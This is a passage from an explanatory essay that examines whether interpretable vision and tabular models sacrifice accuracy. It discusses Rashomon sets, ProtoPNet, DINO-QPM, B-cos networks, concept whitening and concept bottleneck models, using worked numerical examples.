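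The grid project is a good reason to want readable models during development, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Once people have repaired the data, they can train a black box on it too. Rudin's example from medical imaging has a similar limit. Zech and colleagues found that a network reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" printed in the image, which identified the type of machine rather than anything about the patient. A model like that can fail when a hospital buys new equipment. Rudin says an interpretable model would have exposed the problem, but she grants that a black box with a separate explanation would have too.

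### Where the claim is strongest

The evidence is strongest for tabular data, where each column is meaningful on its own, such as age or number of past strokes. Rudin and colleagues say that most algorithms perform similarly on such data and that even logistic regression is often hard to beat. One of their examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, and which can require more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules that an algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. COMPAS and the rules have similar true and false positive rates.

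This result reflects badly on COMPAS, but it's weaker evidence about complex models than it first appears, because it compares a secret formula with a public one. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.

Rudin and her colleagues also accept that one kind of trade-off is real. There is "almost always" a loss of accuracy from sparsity, which means using few variables or rules, and especially in very small models. Their own method for building interpretable models has to set a price on it. In the version for rule lists and trees, the algorithm minimises

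share of training examples misclassified + λ × size of the model

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm gives up as much as one percentage point of training accuracy to make the model one rule shorter. Rudin and colleagues can still call the general trade-off a myth because they don't equate interpretability with sparsity. For photographs, they think sparsity is usually the wrong standard, since a classifier that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand.

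For images, they therefore change the standard to a neural network whose intermediate steps people can inspect, and they call a model partially interpretable if people can follow only some of its calculations. In her earlier paper, Rudin wrote only that "some forms of interpretability" are possible in computer vision without losing accuracy, which is a much weaker claim than the slogan. A decision tree that a judge can follow from start to finish and a deep network with a readable last step both count as interpretable, but success with one is little evidence that the other will succeed.

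### Many good models

There is also a mathematical argument that an accurate and interpretable model should often exist. It starts from the observation in Breiman's essay that many models tend to fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four people give different accounts of the same crimes.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the observation into a definition. Let H again be the full collection of classifiers, and L(h) the average loss of classifier h on the training data. The Rashomon set is the set of nearly best models that Fazelpour considers, with the margin written as ε:

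Rashomon set = {h in H : L(h) ≤ min L + ε}

If the loss is the error rate, the best classifier has an error rate of 8%, and ε is one percentage point, then the set contains every classifier with an error rate of 9% or less. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of H.

Suppose 1% of all classifiers in H are in the Rashomon set, and 500 classifiers in H are interpretable. If those 500 were scattered through H at random, the chance that none of them was in the set would be about 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. If the ratio were 0.01%, the chance would be 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or 95%. So the larger the Rashomon set, the more likely it is that a good interpretable model exists. Semenova and colleagues prove a more careful version that also covers performance on new data. For a collection of 100,000 models and a ratio of at least 1%, their guarantee requires 526 simpler models to hold with 99%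 probability. At a ratio of 0.1%, it requires 5,156.

Interpretable models are not a random sample, and Semenova and colleagues call this version artificial. Their second version instead assumes that similar classifiers have similar losses and that every classifier in the Rashomon set has a simple one close to it. Suppose the losses of two classifiers never differ by more than twice the distance between them, and a simple classifier always lies within 0.01 of each classifier in the set. Then some simple classifier has a loss at most 0.02 above the minimum. A larger Rashomon set contains more simple classifiers because it has room for more separate regions of this size, each with its own simple classifier.

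The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The assumption is reasonable in some cases. Decision trees, for example, are constant over small intervals, and with enough intervals they can approximate any smooth curve. But an input with 150,528 numbers may require an enormous number of intervals, and a tree of that size wouldn't be readable. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify for the range of methods and datasets people use in practice.

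To apply the argument to networks that read raw pixels, researchers would first have to define which networks count as interpretable, and then show that their predictions are close to those of the accurate networks. Showing that many settings of the weights give the same accuracy wouldn't be enough, since rotating AlexNet's neurons gives any number of such settings without changing its predictions. Semenova and colleagues warn that such redundancy can artificially inflate the size of a Rashomon set, and they propose counting distinct patterns of predictions instead.

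One practical sign of a large Rashomon set is that many different algorithms perform about equally well. This is common with tabular data. Photographs look less promising because deep networks are well ahead of older methods, as Rudin and colleagues agree. That doesn't prove the set is small, since very different deep networks can be equally accurate. But it does mean that the theory gives little reason to expect an interpretable network among them, so it would be more convincing to build one and measure its accuracy.

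### Classifying by resemblance: ProtoPNet

Rudin and her colleagues cite several vision networks that they say gain substantial interpretability without sacrificing accuracy. These include concept bottleneck models, concept whitening (which aligns a layer's axes with named concepts) and ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Rudin and others introduced in 2019. ProtoPNet classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with typical parts of each class, much as a birdwatcher might compare a bird's shoulder with one in a field guide.

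Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, describe the calculation in three steps:

1. An ordinary convolutional network, called the backbone, turns the photograph into a grid of vectors, f(x). Each position in the grid corresponds roughly to a patch of the image.
2. The model compares every vector in the grid with each of its prototypes, which are vectors it learned in training. It keeps only the best match for each prototype: gⱼ = max over positions of sim(pⱼ, f(x) at that position).
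3. For every class, the model takes a weighted sum of these similarities and converts the sums into probabilities.

Suppose a model has two prototypes for each class. In a photograph of a red-winged blackbird, the best match for the "red shoulder" prototype has a similarity of 0.9, and the best match for "glossy back" has 0.8. With weights of 5 and 3, the red-winged blackbird scores 5 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.8 = 6.9. The best matches for the yellow-headed blackbird's prototypes are weaker, at 0.3 for the head and 0.7 for the back, so that class scores 5 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.7 = 3.6. If these were the only classes, the model would give the red-winged blackbird a probability of about 96%. A user can compare the matched patches with the prototypes and see how much each pair added to the score.

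The original ProtoPNet model for CUB had ten prototypes for each of the 200 species. Nobody could easily take in all 2,000, but the explanation for one photograph is short. The prototypes have no names, and the labels in the example are only what a person might call them. ProtoPNet therefore needs no list of concepts and avoids the limit that a short list puts on a concept bottleneck model.

The problem is in the second step. The model measures similarity between vectors that a deep network produced, and nothing ensures that this measure agrees with what people see. Two patches can have nearly identical vectors because they tend to occur in photographs of the same species, even if one shows a shoulder and the other shows reeds. A vector near the end of a deep network can also depend on most of the image, so the match may come from outside the displayed patch. The user sees two pictures that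 the model rates as similar but can't check in what respect they are similar.

Hoffmann and colleagues made this objection in 2021, in a paper on the shortcomings of prototypes in a network's internal space. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) repeats it, calls the interpretability of prototype models deceiving, and cites HIVE, a 2022 framework by Kim and colleagues for testing visual explanations on people. Answering the objection requires such a test, because a designer can verify that the weighted sum is correct, but only users can show whether the resemblances mean anything to them. Donnelly and colleagues, including Rudin and Chen, acknowledge "standing concerns" about ProtoPNets, citing Hoffmann and colleagues among others.

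### Repairing a prototype model

Donnelly and colleagues also tested whether people can use prototypes to find and fix errors, as Rudin's argument about repair would predict. They built a version of the Rashomon set for ProtoPNets, the first for computer vision. The full set would be impossible to compute, so they froze the backbone and prototypes and searched only for weights in the third step that kept the training loss low. When a user rejects a prototype, the program finds a set of weights that does not use it, usually within seconds. If no such weights exist, the program reports this.

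In one experiment, researchers added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species, and trained a ProtoPNet that learned to detect the squares. They asked 31 people recruited online to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. Participants removed 81 prototypes on average and took about 34 minutes. Validation accuracy changed by −0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Non-experts could therefore recognise an obvious error in a model with thousands of parts, but real errors are rarely this obvious.

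The second experiment used a real medical dataset of skin lesion photographs in seven categories. The model had 21 prototypes, and the researchers judged that ten of them either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program reported that it couldn't remove the tenth without leaving the Rashomon set, and when the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

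The warning is a strength of the method, as Donnelly and colleagues say, but the result also shows how the conflict between accuracy and interpretability can return inside an interpretable model. The prototype looked irrelevant to the people inspecting it, yet more than 12 points of the model's accuracy depended on it. The explanation didn't show whether the prototype carried medically useful information that they couldn't see or the model was exploiting a quirk of the dataset.

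Their Rashomon set also can't settle whether the most accurate networks have interpretable equivalents. Every model in it is a ProtoPNet with the same backbone, so it shows only that there are many ways to weight a given set of prototypes.

### Five features per bird

Zimmermann and colleagues try to make the classes readable without relying on resemblance. They start from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a large collection of unlabelled images. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares, represents each as a vector and mixes information between these vectors layer by layer. It also has a vector called the CLS token, which summarises the whole image and is normally the one classifiers use.

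DINO-QPM keeps DINOv2 frozen and does not use the CLS token. A small trainable network with four layers turns the vector for each square of the image into 512 features, and the model averages each feature over the image. An optimisation procedure then picks 50 of the 512 and assigns exactly five to each class. It selects for features that correlate with the class, differ from each other and respond to a small area. After another round of training, the score for a class is the unweighted sum of its five features.

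This makes some comparisons simple. Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four of their five features. The shared features cancel out, so the choice between them depends only on which species' remaining feature is larger. The remaining feature for Brewer's blackbird responds around the beak, which ornithologists also use to tell the two species apart.

Zimmermann and colleagues report that DINO-QPM is more accurate than the linear probe they trained on DINOv2, with 88.3% against 87.9% on CUB and 94.0% against 91.7% on Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models. The gap on CUB is only 0.4 points, and DINO-QPM's accuracy varied by about 0.3 points from run to run. They also point out that their probe did worse than the one in the original DINOv2 paper, because the original evaluation could use the outputs of several layers and the averaged patch vectors as well as the CLS token. DINO-QPM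 is also a more powerful classifier than a linear probe, because it has four trainable layers that reshape the features before it classifies them, and a linear probe has none.

A better test of the constraint holds the rest of the model fixed. The same team's ResNet-50 results come closer to this. Imposing five features per class reduced accuracy from 83.9% to 82.9% on CUB and from 92.5% to 92.1% on cars. With DINOv2, the unconstrained version got 78.1% on CUB, ten points below the constrained one. That gap may come partly from a second stage of training, which only the constrained version had and which penalized scattered activity. Accuracy rose sharply as the researchers strengthened this penalty, and they don't separate its effect from that of having only five features.

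Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a readable final step must greatly reduce accuracy. DINO-QPM was restricted to fifty features, with five per class, and lost about a point at most in these comparisons. How much this severe restriction improves interpretability is less certain. On CUB, 95% of the activity behind DINO-QPM's decisions fell on or just around the bird, against 43% for the linear probe, so the features are at least about birds. But nobody has tied them to named concepts, and the paper's measures of interpretability are all automatic. The paper also shows photographs of the least flycatcher that the unconstrained model gets right and DINO-QPM gets wrong, and attributes the difference to the unconstrained model using cues outside the bird. If so, the less interpretable model did better on these photographs by relying on a shortcut, which would help on the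 test set but might hurt elsewhere.

### Networks that are linear for each image

B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022, change the layers themselves. A B-cos neuron scales its weight vector w to length 1, written ŵ, takes the usual weighted sum of its inputs x, and multiplies the sum by a factor that depends on the angle between the weights and the input:

output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × ŵᵀx

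With B = 1, this is an ordinary linear neuron with scaled weights. With B = 2, a neuron responds strongly only if its weights point in nearly the same direction as its input. The blackbird's activations are 4 for red patch and 2 for black plumage. A neuron with weight only on red patch has a cosine of 0.89 with this input and outputs 0.89 × 4 ≈ 3.6, while a neuron with weight only on black plumage has a cosine of 0.45 and outputs 0.45 × 2 ≈ 0.9. The stronger signal, originally twice the weaker one, is now four times as large. Training therefore pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the images. This alignment between weights and inputs is different from both concept alignment and similarity alignment.

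For a given image, the cosine factor is just a number, so the neuron multiplies its input by a fixed set of weights. The same is true of every layer, and multiplying all the layers together gives a single matrix for the whole network:

y(x) = W(x) x

Each row of W(x) belongs to one class and has a weight for every input value. If an image had only three values, 2, 1 and 3, and the row for "red-winged blackbird" was 1.5, −1 and 0.5, multiplying each value by its weight would give contributions of 3, −1 and 1.5, for a class score of 3.5. These contributions add up to the network's real output, whereas a saliency map usually approximates what the network did.

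An exact linear form isn't enough to make a network readable. An ordinary ReLU network without biases can also be written as W(x)x, because for any one image ReLU multiplies each value by either 1 or 0, but its matrix tends to look like noise. The B-cos design helps because it puts pressure on the weights that makes the rows of W(x) resemble the objects they detect. W(x) still changes with every image, so it explains one decision at a time and doesn't give a general rule that someone could read in advance.

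Until recently, the main obstacle was that B-cos networks had to be trained from scratch. A 2024 conversion method, B-cosification, worked well on convolutional networks but poorly on vision transformers. *Align Once to Explain* (Maser, Gairola and colleagues, CVPR 2026) describes a better method, ALOE. It copies a pretrained transformer, replaces the copy's linear layers with B-cos layers and removes the biases. It then trains the copy on unlabelled images until, for each image, the copy's internal vectors point in the same directions as the original's at one third, two thirds and the full depth of the network. This training is needed only once, and anyone can then train a linear probe on the copy for a new task.

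They applied ALOE to DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, to SigLIP2, which learned to match images with captions in the way CLIP does, and to an older transformer trained on labelled images. The accuracy of linear probes on ImageNet was as follows:

| Pretrained model | Original | B-cosification | ALOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised transformer | 80.74% | 71.76% | 81.00% |
| SigLIP2 | 84.24% | 75.84% | 83.67% |
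| DINOv3 | 84.34% | 78.86% | 83.75% |

The two modern models lost about 0.6 points, though a chart in the same paper shows slightly smaller losses of 0.4 and 0.3. In that chart, the loss shrinks as the DINOv3 models get larger, from 0.9 points in the smallest to 0.3 in the largest. Averaged over ten datasets, the loss was 1.2 points for SigLIP2 and 0.8 for DINOv3. It was much larger for recognising types of aircraft, where SigLIP2 fell from 75.5% to 70.1% and DINOv3 from 80.3% to 77.2%. Fine distinctions seem to suffer most on that dataset, although results for flowers and cars, which also require them, hardly changed.

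To test the explanations, Maser and colleagues arranged photographs of different classes in a grid. They scored each explanation by the share of it that fell on the photograph of the class being explained. SigLIP2 scored 84.2% after conversion, while the original model scored 54.4% when explained with AttnLRP, a method for explaining trained transformers. DINOv3 gained about 21 percentage points.

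This is probably the best evidence for Rudin's view in large vision models. The converted networks are within a point of the originals on ImageNet, so they would belong to a Rashomon set with quite a narrow margin, and their explanations are exact. However, the method needs an opaque model to copy. Converting SigLIP2 took about three million images, but training the original took around ten billion. ALOE doesn't show that a B-cos network trained from scratch could have reached the same accuracy.

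The B-cos explanations also show only which pixels raised the score for "red-winged blackbird" and by how much. If most of the contribution comes from the shoulder, a user still has to guess whether the network responded to its colour, its shape or the edge between red and black. Rudin made the same complaint about saliency maps, and making the map exact resolves only part of it. The B-cos design doesn't require any neuron to represent a red shoulder patch.

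## The view that concept alignment removes the cost

Concept alignment would give the red shoulder patch its own neuron. Supporters think this reduces accuracy little or not at all, and sometimes improves it. In TechTalks' *Deep learning doesn't need to be a black box*, Rudin, who helped develop one of the methods, says that research by her lab and others has shown that a model can be interpretable and still perform just as well. The claim starts from the fact from linear algebra that changing a layer's axes doesn't remove any information from it.

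### Rotating a layer for free

Suppose z is the list of activations in some layer, and the next step multiplies z by a matrix of weights, W. For any orthogonal matrix Q, multiplying by Qᵀ undoes multiplying by Q, so

Wz = (WQᵀ)(Qz)

The right-hand side describes a second network, with neurons Qz and next-layer weights WQᵀ, that gives the same output as the first for every image. Bau and colleagues relied on this when they rotated AlexNet's readable neurons into unreadable ones without affecting accuracy. Supporters of concept alignment apply the same reasoning in reverse. They argue that if a network's neurons are mixtures, a rotation that puts each concept on its own axis makes the network easier to read without losing accuracy.

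For example, suppose a network represents a red patch along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and black plumage along (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to it. A blackbird with a red-patch strength of 4 and a black-plumage strength of 2 then has the activations

4 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.8, 4.4)

Neither activation, 0.8 or 4.4, means much by itself. If the weights for "red-winged blackbird" are 0.5 and 1.5, the score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 1.5 × 4.4 = 7. If the rows of the rotation matrix Q are the two concept directions, the rotated activations are 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 4.4 = 4 and −0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 4.4 = 2, which are the strengths of the two concepts. The same rotation turns the weights into 1.5 and 0.5, so the score is still 1.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 7.

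Later layers also seem to reach similar accuracy when they learn from rotated activations. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the researchers froze AlexNet's convolutional layers and retrained the three layers above them from scratch, once on the original activations and once on randomly rotated ones. Both versions improved on the original network's accuracy of 50.3% by a similar amount.

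A rotation preserves angles, so it can put concepts on separate axes only if their directions are already perpendicular. If they aren't, an invertible matrix A can separate them instead without changing Wz, because Wz = (WA⁻¹)(Az). But no such matrix can give every feature its own axis when a layer stores more features than it has neurons. The toy network that arranged five features in a pentagon had only two dimensions, so at most two of those features could have their own axes.

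The argument also requires the step after the rotation to be linear. Suppose both networks apply a ReLU just before the class weights. A crow with a black-plumage strength of 5 and no red patch has the original activations 5 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−4, 3). Without the ReLU, the original network's score for "red-winged blackbird" is 0.5 × (−4) + 1.5 × 3 = 2.5. The rotated network has activations of 0 and 5, so its score is also 1.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. With the ReLU, the original activations become 0 and 3, and the score rises to 4.5. The rotated activations contain no negative numbers, so that network's score stays at 2.5. No other choice of class weights would make the two networks give the same scores for every image, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero along different axes in each network.

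A ReLU network can still compute the same function after some changes to its neurons. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) lists the two classical ones, reordering the neurons and rescaling them by positive numbers, but not general rotations.

This may be why some concepts end up on single neurons without anyone training for it. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeats the rotation experiment on layers with and without an activation function such as ReLU. Rotating layers without one didn't reduce the number of interpretable neurons, but those models had far fewer to begin with. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) concludes that a network's axes matter, though no single set is necessary for a given accuracy. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that no axes are special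 in a transformer's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. The argument for free rotation should apply most directly there.

### Concept whitening

In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Zhi Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) built a module that finds such a rotation during training and replaces one batch-normalisation layer in a convolutional network.

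Batch normalisation treats each neuron separately, shifting and rescaling it so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. Whitening also removes the correlations between neurons. If μ is the average activation vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, the whitened activations are

ψ(z) = M(z − μ), where MᵀM = Σ⁻¹

Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Their activations, plotted against each other, form an ellipse with a variance of 1.6 along one diagonal and 0.4 along the other. Whitening divides the activations along the first diagonal by √1.6 and those along the second by √0.4, which turns the ellipse into a circle. A circle stays the same under any rotation, so rotated activations are still whitened, and the method can choose the rotation that best aligns the axes with the concepts.

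To make this choice, it needs a set of example images for each of k concepts. Write qⱼ for the axis reserved for concept j, which is a column of the rotation matrix Q. The method looks for axes that

maximise Σⱼ (average of qⱼᵀψ(z) over the examples of concept j), subject to QᵀQ = I

Images of beds should therefore have high values on the "bed" axis, while the constraint keeps all the axes perpendicular. For most batches, training holds Q fixed and adjusts the other weights to reduce classification errors, as in ordinary training. After every 20 batches, it holds the other weights fixed and rotates Q slightly to increase the sum above.

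The concept examples therefore only select a direction among the features that classification has produced, and never directly train the network to detect a concept. When Chen and colleagues put the module in the second layer of a network, the images with the highest values on the "airplane" axis tended to show a white or grey object against a blue background. The axis was labelled "airplane" even though a layer that early has no features for whole aeroplanes.

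The main test used Places365, a collection of photographs in 365 scene categories. The concepts came from MS COCO, whose annotators drew boxes around 80 kinds of object, and Chen and colleagues cropped the images to the boxes. They started from pretrained networks, replaced one layer and trained for one more pass through the data. In each of five runs they aligned three randomly chosen concepts, and they averaged accuracy over the different layers where they had tried the module:

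| Network | Original accuracy | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

The rotation argument doesn't guarantee this result, because a ReLU normally follows batch normalisation in these networks. The modified networks had one more pass through the training data than the originals, which evidently let the other layers adjust and may also account for the small gains.

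Accuracy depended slightly on where the module was. In ResNet18, it was about 54.0% with the module in most of the early and middle layers but 53.5% with it in the sixteenth, one percentage point below the original network. The alignment worked best in that same layer. Chen and colleagues measured how often an image of a concept scored higher on that concept's axis than an image of another concept did. Between the second layer and the sixteenth, this rose from 82% to 99% for "airplane" and from 69% to 91% for "bed". Whitening also separated the concepts from each other. The average cosine similarity between images of different concepts was around 0.74 in an ordinary network and 0.05 with the module.

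The one-point loss is small, but Chen and colleagues named only a few neurons. They tested accuracy with three to nine concepts at a time, in a network whose sixteenth layer has 512 neurons. Accuracy fell by less than half a point as the number of concepts rose from three to nine, which is weak evidence about the effect of naming all 512 neurons. Rudin and colleagues count the unnamed neurons as a disadvantage of the method. They also point out that naming 500 neurons would require loading examples of 500 concepts during training, which would take a long time.

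In a smaller experiment, the network had to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. The two named concepts were whether the patient was under 20 and whether the lesion was at least 10 millimetres wide. Accuracy, averaged over the two classes, rose from 71.65% to 72.26%, perhaps because whitening makes training more stable. The researchers measured the importance of each axis by shuffling its values between images and checking how much the loss increased. Shuffling the age axis made almost no difference. The most important axis was an unnamed one, and the images with the highest values on it suggested that it responded to the border of the lesion, which doctors also look at.

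### Concepts that occur together

Whitening makes neurons uncorrelated across the training photographs, but many concepts are correlated. Beds appear in nearly every photograph of a bedroom and in few other scenes. If one neuron represented "bed" and another "bedroom", at least one of them would sometimes be wrong.

We can calculate the size of this error. A correlation behaves like the cosine of an angle, so two concepts with a correlation of 0.8 are about 37 degrees apart, while two uncorrelated neurons are 90 degrees apart. If the neurons share the mismatch equally, each is about 27 degrees away from its concept. Its correlation is then 0.89 with the concept it is named after and 0.45 with the other one. Part of the "bed" neuron's activation would be a negative response to bedrooms without beds.

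Two aligned neurons can still be active for the same image. In the whitened networks, a photograph of a person in bed had high values on both the "person" and "bed" axes. A problem arises only when two concepts tend to occur together across the whole dataset. This rarely happened in the main experiments, because the researchers aligned a few kinds of object at a time, and "bedroom" was one of the classes the network had to predict. Cropping the concept images also removed much of the surrounding room from the examples of beds, though not from the photographs that determine which neurons are correlated.

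Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict for related concepts such as "airplane" and "sky". They suggest grouping neurons by topic and allowing correlations only within a group. A later paper, *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023), arranges 21 concepts in a tree and adds a constraint that keeps related parent and child concepts close.

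In *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021) also work with groups of neurons, but don't name any concepts in advance. Their training objective rewards the neurons in a group for being active in the same part of an image. They trained a network to detect whether a square was present in artificial pictures of coloured shapes. Its second layer had detectors for 14 of the 15 possible concepts, compared with 10 under ordinary training. They chose soft penalties because they thought strict constraints on activations could limit what a network can represent.

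### Concept bottleneck models

Concept whitening leaves most of a layer unnamed, whereas in a concept bottleneck model every neuron in one layer stands for a named concept, and the class prediction depends on that layer alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) report in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that researchers had built such systems by 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but deep networks trained directly on the classes soon outperformed them. They think this contributed to the belief that using concepts reduces accuracy.

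Koh and colleagues rebuilt the idea with deep networks. They take an ordinary network, resize one of its layers to have k neurons, and train each neuron to predict one of k concepts. The first part of the model, g, turns an image x into predicted concepts, and the second part, f, turns those into a class. There are three ways to train them:

- Independent training teaches g to predict the concepts and f to predict the class from the true concept labels. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
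- Sequential training teaches g first and then trains f on the concepts that g predicts, including its mistakes.
- Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise a combined loss.

If y is the true class and cⱼ is the true value of concept j, the joint loss is

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_Cⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The first term measures the error in the class, and the second adds up the errors in the concepts. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. With λ = 0.01, reducing the total concept loss by 1 lowers the overall loss as much as reducing the class loss by 0.01. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows very large, the result approaches that of sequential training.

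Koh and colleagues tested the models on two tasks. The first was to identify bird species in CUB, using 112 of the bird attributes as concepts. The second was to grade osteoarthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. The comparison included a standard model with the same narrow layer but no concept labels, a model without the narrow layer, and a multitask model that learned to predict the concepts but didn't have to base its final prediction on them.

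| Model | Error on CUB | Error on knee X-rays (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| No narrow layer | 17.3% | 0.443 |
| Multitask | 16.2% | 0.425 |

Koh and colleagues call the accuracies comparable. This is fair for the X-rays, where the joint and sequential models did better than the standard one, but generous for CUB. On CUB, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard model's, well beyond the variation between runs, and the independent model's was 6.5 points higher. Koh and colleagues do acknowledge some trade-off on this dataset when they plot class errors against concept errors.

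The X-ray result also depends on how the researchers prepared the task. They merged the two lowest of the original five grades, 0 and 1, because the concept labels couldn't distinguish most grade 0 X-rays from grade 1 X-rays. Radiologists hadn't recorded most of the concepts for people without signs of arthritis. Merging the grades was reasonable, but it removed a distinction that would have limited the accuracy of a concept bottleneck and that a standard model might have learned from the images. The researchers also dropped eight rare concepts, partly because including them made the grading worse.

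The remaining concepts were close to an ideal case because radiologists use them directly to assign the grade. Given these concepts, a model has nearly all the information that determines the answer. Bird identification is further from this ideal, since few people would identify a bird from 112 yes-or-no attributes if they could look at it.

### Concept labels as extra supervision

Supporters have two reasons for thinking that alignment may leave accuracy unchanged or even raise it. One is that concept labels give the model more to learn from. If a photograph of a red-winged blackbird is labeled with the bird's shoulder patch as well as its species, the model can use what it learns about the patch to recognize other species.

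The X-ray results support this. With about a quarter of the training data, the sequential bottleneck did as well as the standard model with all of it. That could matter in medicine, where collecting another X-ray may be harder than asking a doctor to add labels to an existing one. There was no similar reduction in the data needed on CUB. The standard model and the joint bottleneck were more accurate than the other bottlenecks at every training set size, and the joint bottleneck was slightly ahead of the standard model only with little data.

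Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation in a simplified setting, where the concepts are linear functions of d input values, the target is a linear function of k concepts, and both contain random noise. They compare the excess error of each model, meaning its error beyond that of the best possible prediction. With a very large training set, the ratio of the independent bottleneck's excess error to the standard model's is at most

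((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_Y² is the variance of the noise in the target and σ_C² is the variance of the noise in the concepts. Suppose there are 10 concepts and 1,000 input values. If the noise variance is 1 for the target and 0.1 for the concepts, the ratio is at most (0.01 + 0.1)/1.1 = 0.1, so the bottleneck has no more than a tenth of the standard model's excess error. If the two noise variances are the other way round, the limit is 0.91 and the advantage almost disappears. Clean concept labels help because the model can use them to learn the difficult step from 1,000 inputs, and then needs the noisy target only to set ten weights.

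In the terms of Dziugaite and colleagues, this is a reduction in estimation error. The calculation has no approximation error because it assumes that the target depends on the input only through the listed concepts. It therefore explains how a bottleneck can perform better when the list is complete, but leaves out approximation error, the main reason it might perform worse.

The kind of label may matter too. Crowdworkers who weren't bird experts labeled the CUB attributes, with only one worker for each label. The labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". A brown, streaked female red-winged blackbird therefore has the same labels as a black male with red shoulders. After the vote, the concept labels add nothing about a particular photograph that the species label doesn't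 already imply. They still provide information about which species share which attributes, but less than a radiologist's reading of each X-ray would.

The multitask results help to separate the effect of the concept labels from that of the bottleneck. On the X-rays, adding the labels without a bottleneck reduced the error from 0.441 to 0.425. The joint bottleneck's error was 0.418, but its difference from 0.425 is within the variation between runs. On the CUB bird images, the labels reduced the error from 17.5% to 16.2%, but the joint bottleneck, trained with the same labels, had an error of 19.9%. Making the class depend only on the concepts therefore raised the error by 3.7 percentage points on CUB and had no clear effect on the X-rays. Since the labels can improve accuracy without a bottleneck, a gain over a network trained without them is weak evidence that alignment itself does not reduce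 accuracy.

### Correcting a concept

The other reason to expect a gain is that people can correct a bottleneck's mistakes while it is in use. Suppose a model has the same class weights as before, so that "red-winged blackbird" gives 1.5 to a red patch and 0.5 to black plumage, and "crow" gives them −1 and 1.5. A blackbird sits in deep shade, and the model predicts black plumage (1) but no red patch (0). The scores are 0.5 for the blackbird and 1.5 for the crow, so the model answers "crow". A user who can see a little red can change the 0 to 1 without knowing the species. The scores become 2 and 0.5, and the answer changes to "red-winged blackbird".

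Koh and colleagues simulated such users by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On CUB, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the possible wing colours, and only where the relevant part of the bird was visible. Accuracy rose substantially for the independent and sequential models, but only after several corrections.

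These figures are optimistic for real users. The simulated user never makes a mistake, and on CUB the "true" values were the majority labels for the species, so each correction gave the model information about the correct species. The X-ray labels mostly came from a single radiologist, which makes that test more realistic. Koh and colleagues see hints in the results that a radiologist working with the model could do better than either alone, but say that proper studies with people would be needed to confirm it.

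Accuracy before correction also traded off against accuracy after it. On the X-rays, the independent bottleneck was slightly worse than the other two models when nobody intervened, but better than both once all ten concepts were correct. Its second part was trained on true concepts, so it worked best when it received them. The other models' second parts were trained on predicted concepts, including the errors, so true values could differ from their training inputs.

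This conflict matters most for the joint model on CUB, which came closest to the standard model's accuracy. Correcting its concepts didn't improve its predictions. Koh and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the model uses unbounded scores instead of probabilities, so they had to pick an arbitrary high or low score to stand for "yes" or "no". When they based the class prediction on probabilities, corrections worked better, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

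The weight on the concepts, λ, may have contributed. It was 0.01 for the CUB model. When Koh and colleagues tried that value on the X-rays instead of their usual 1, the neurons matched the concepts less well and correcting them slightly increased the error. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) also describes joint training as giving higher initial accuracy but making corrections less effective. On CUB, then, no single model had both of the benefits that supporters claim, because the most accurate bottleneck was the one that users could do least to correct.

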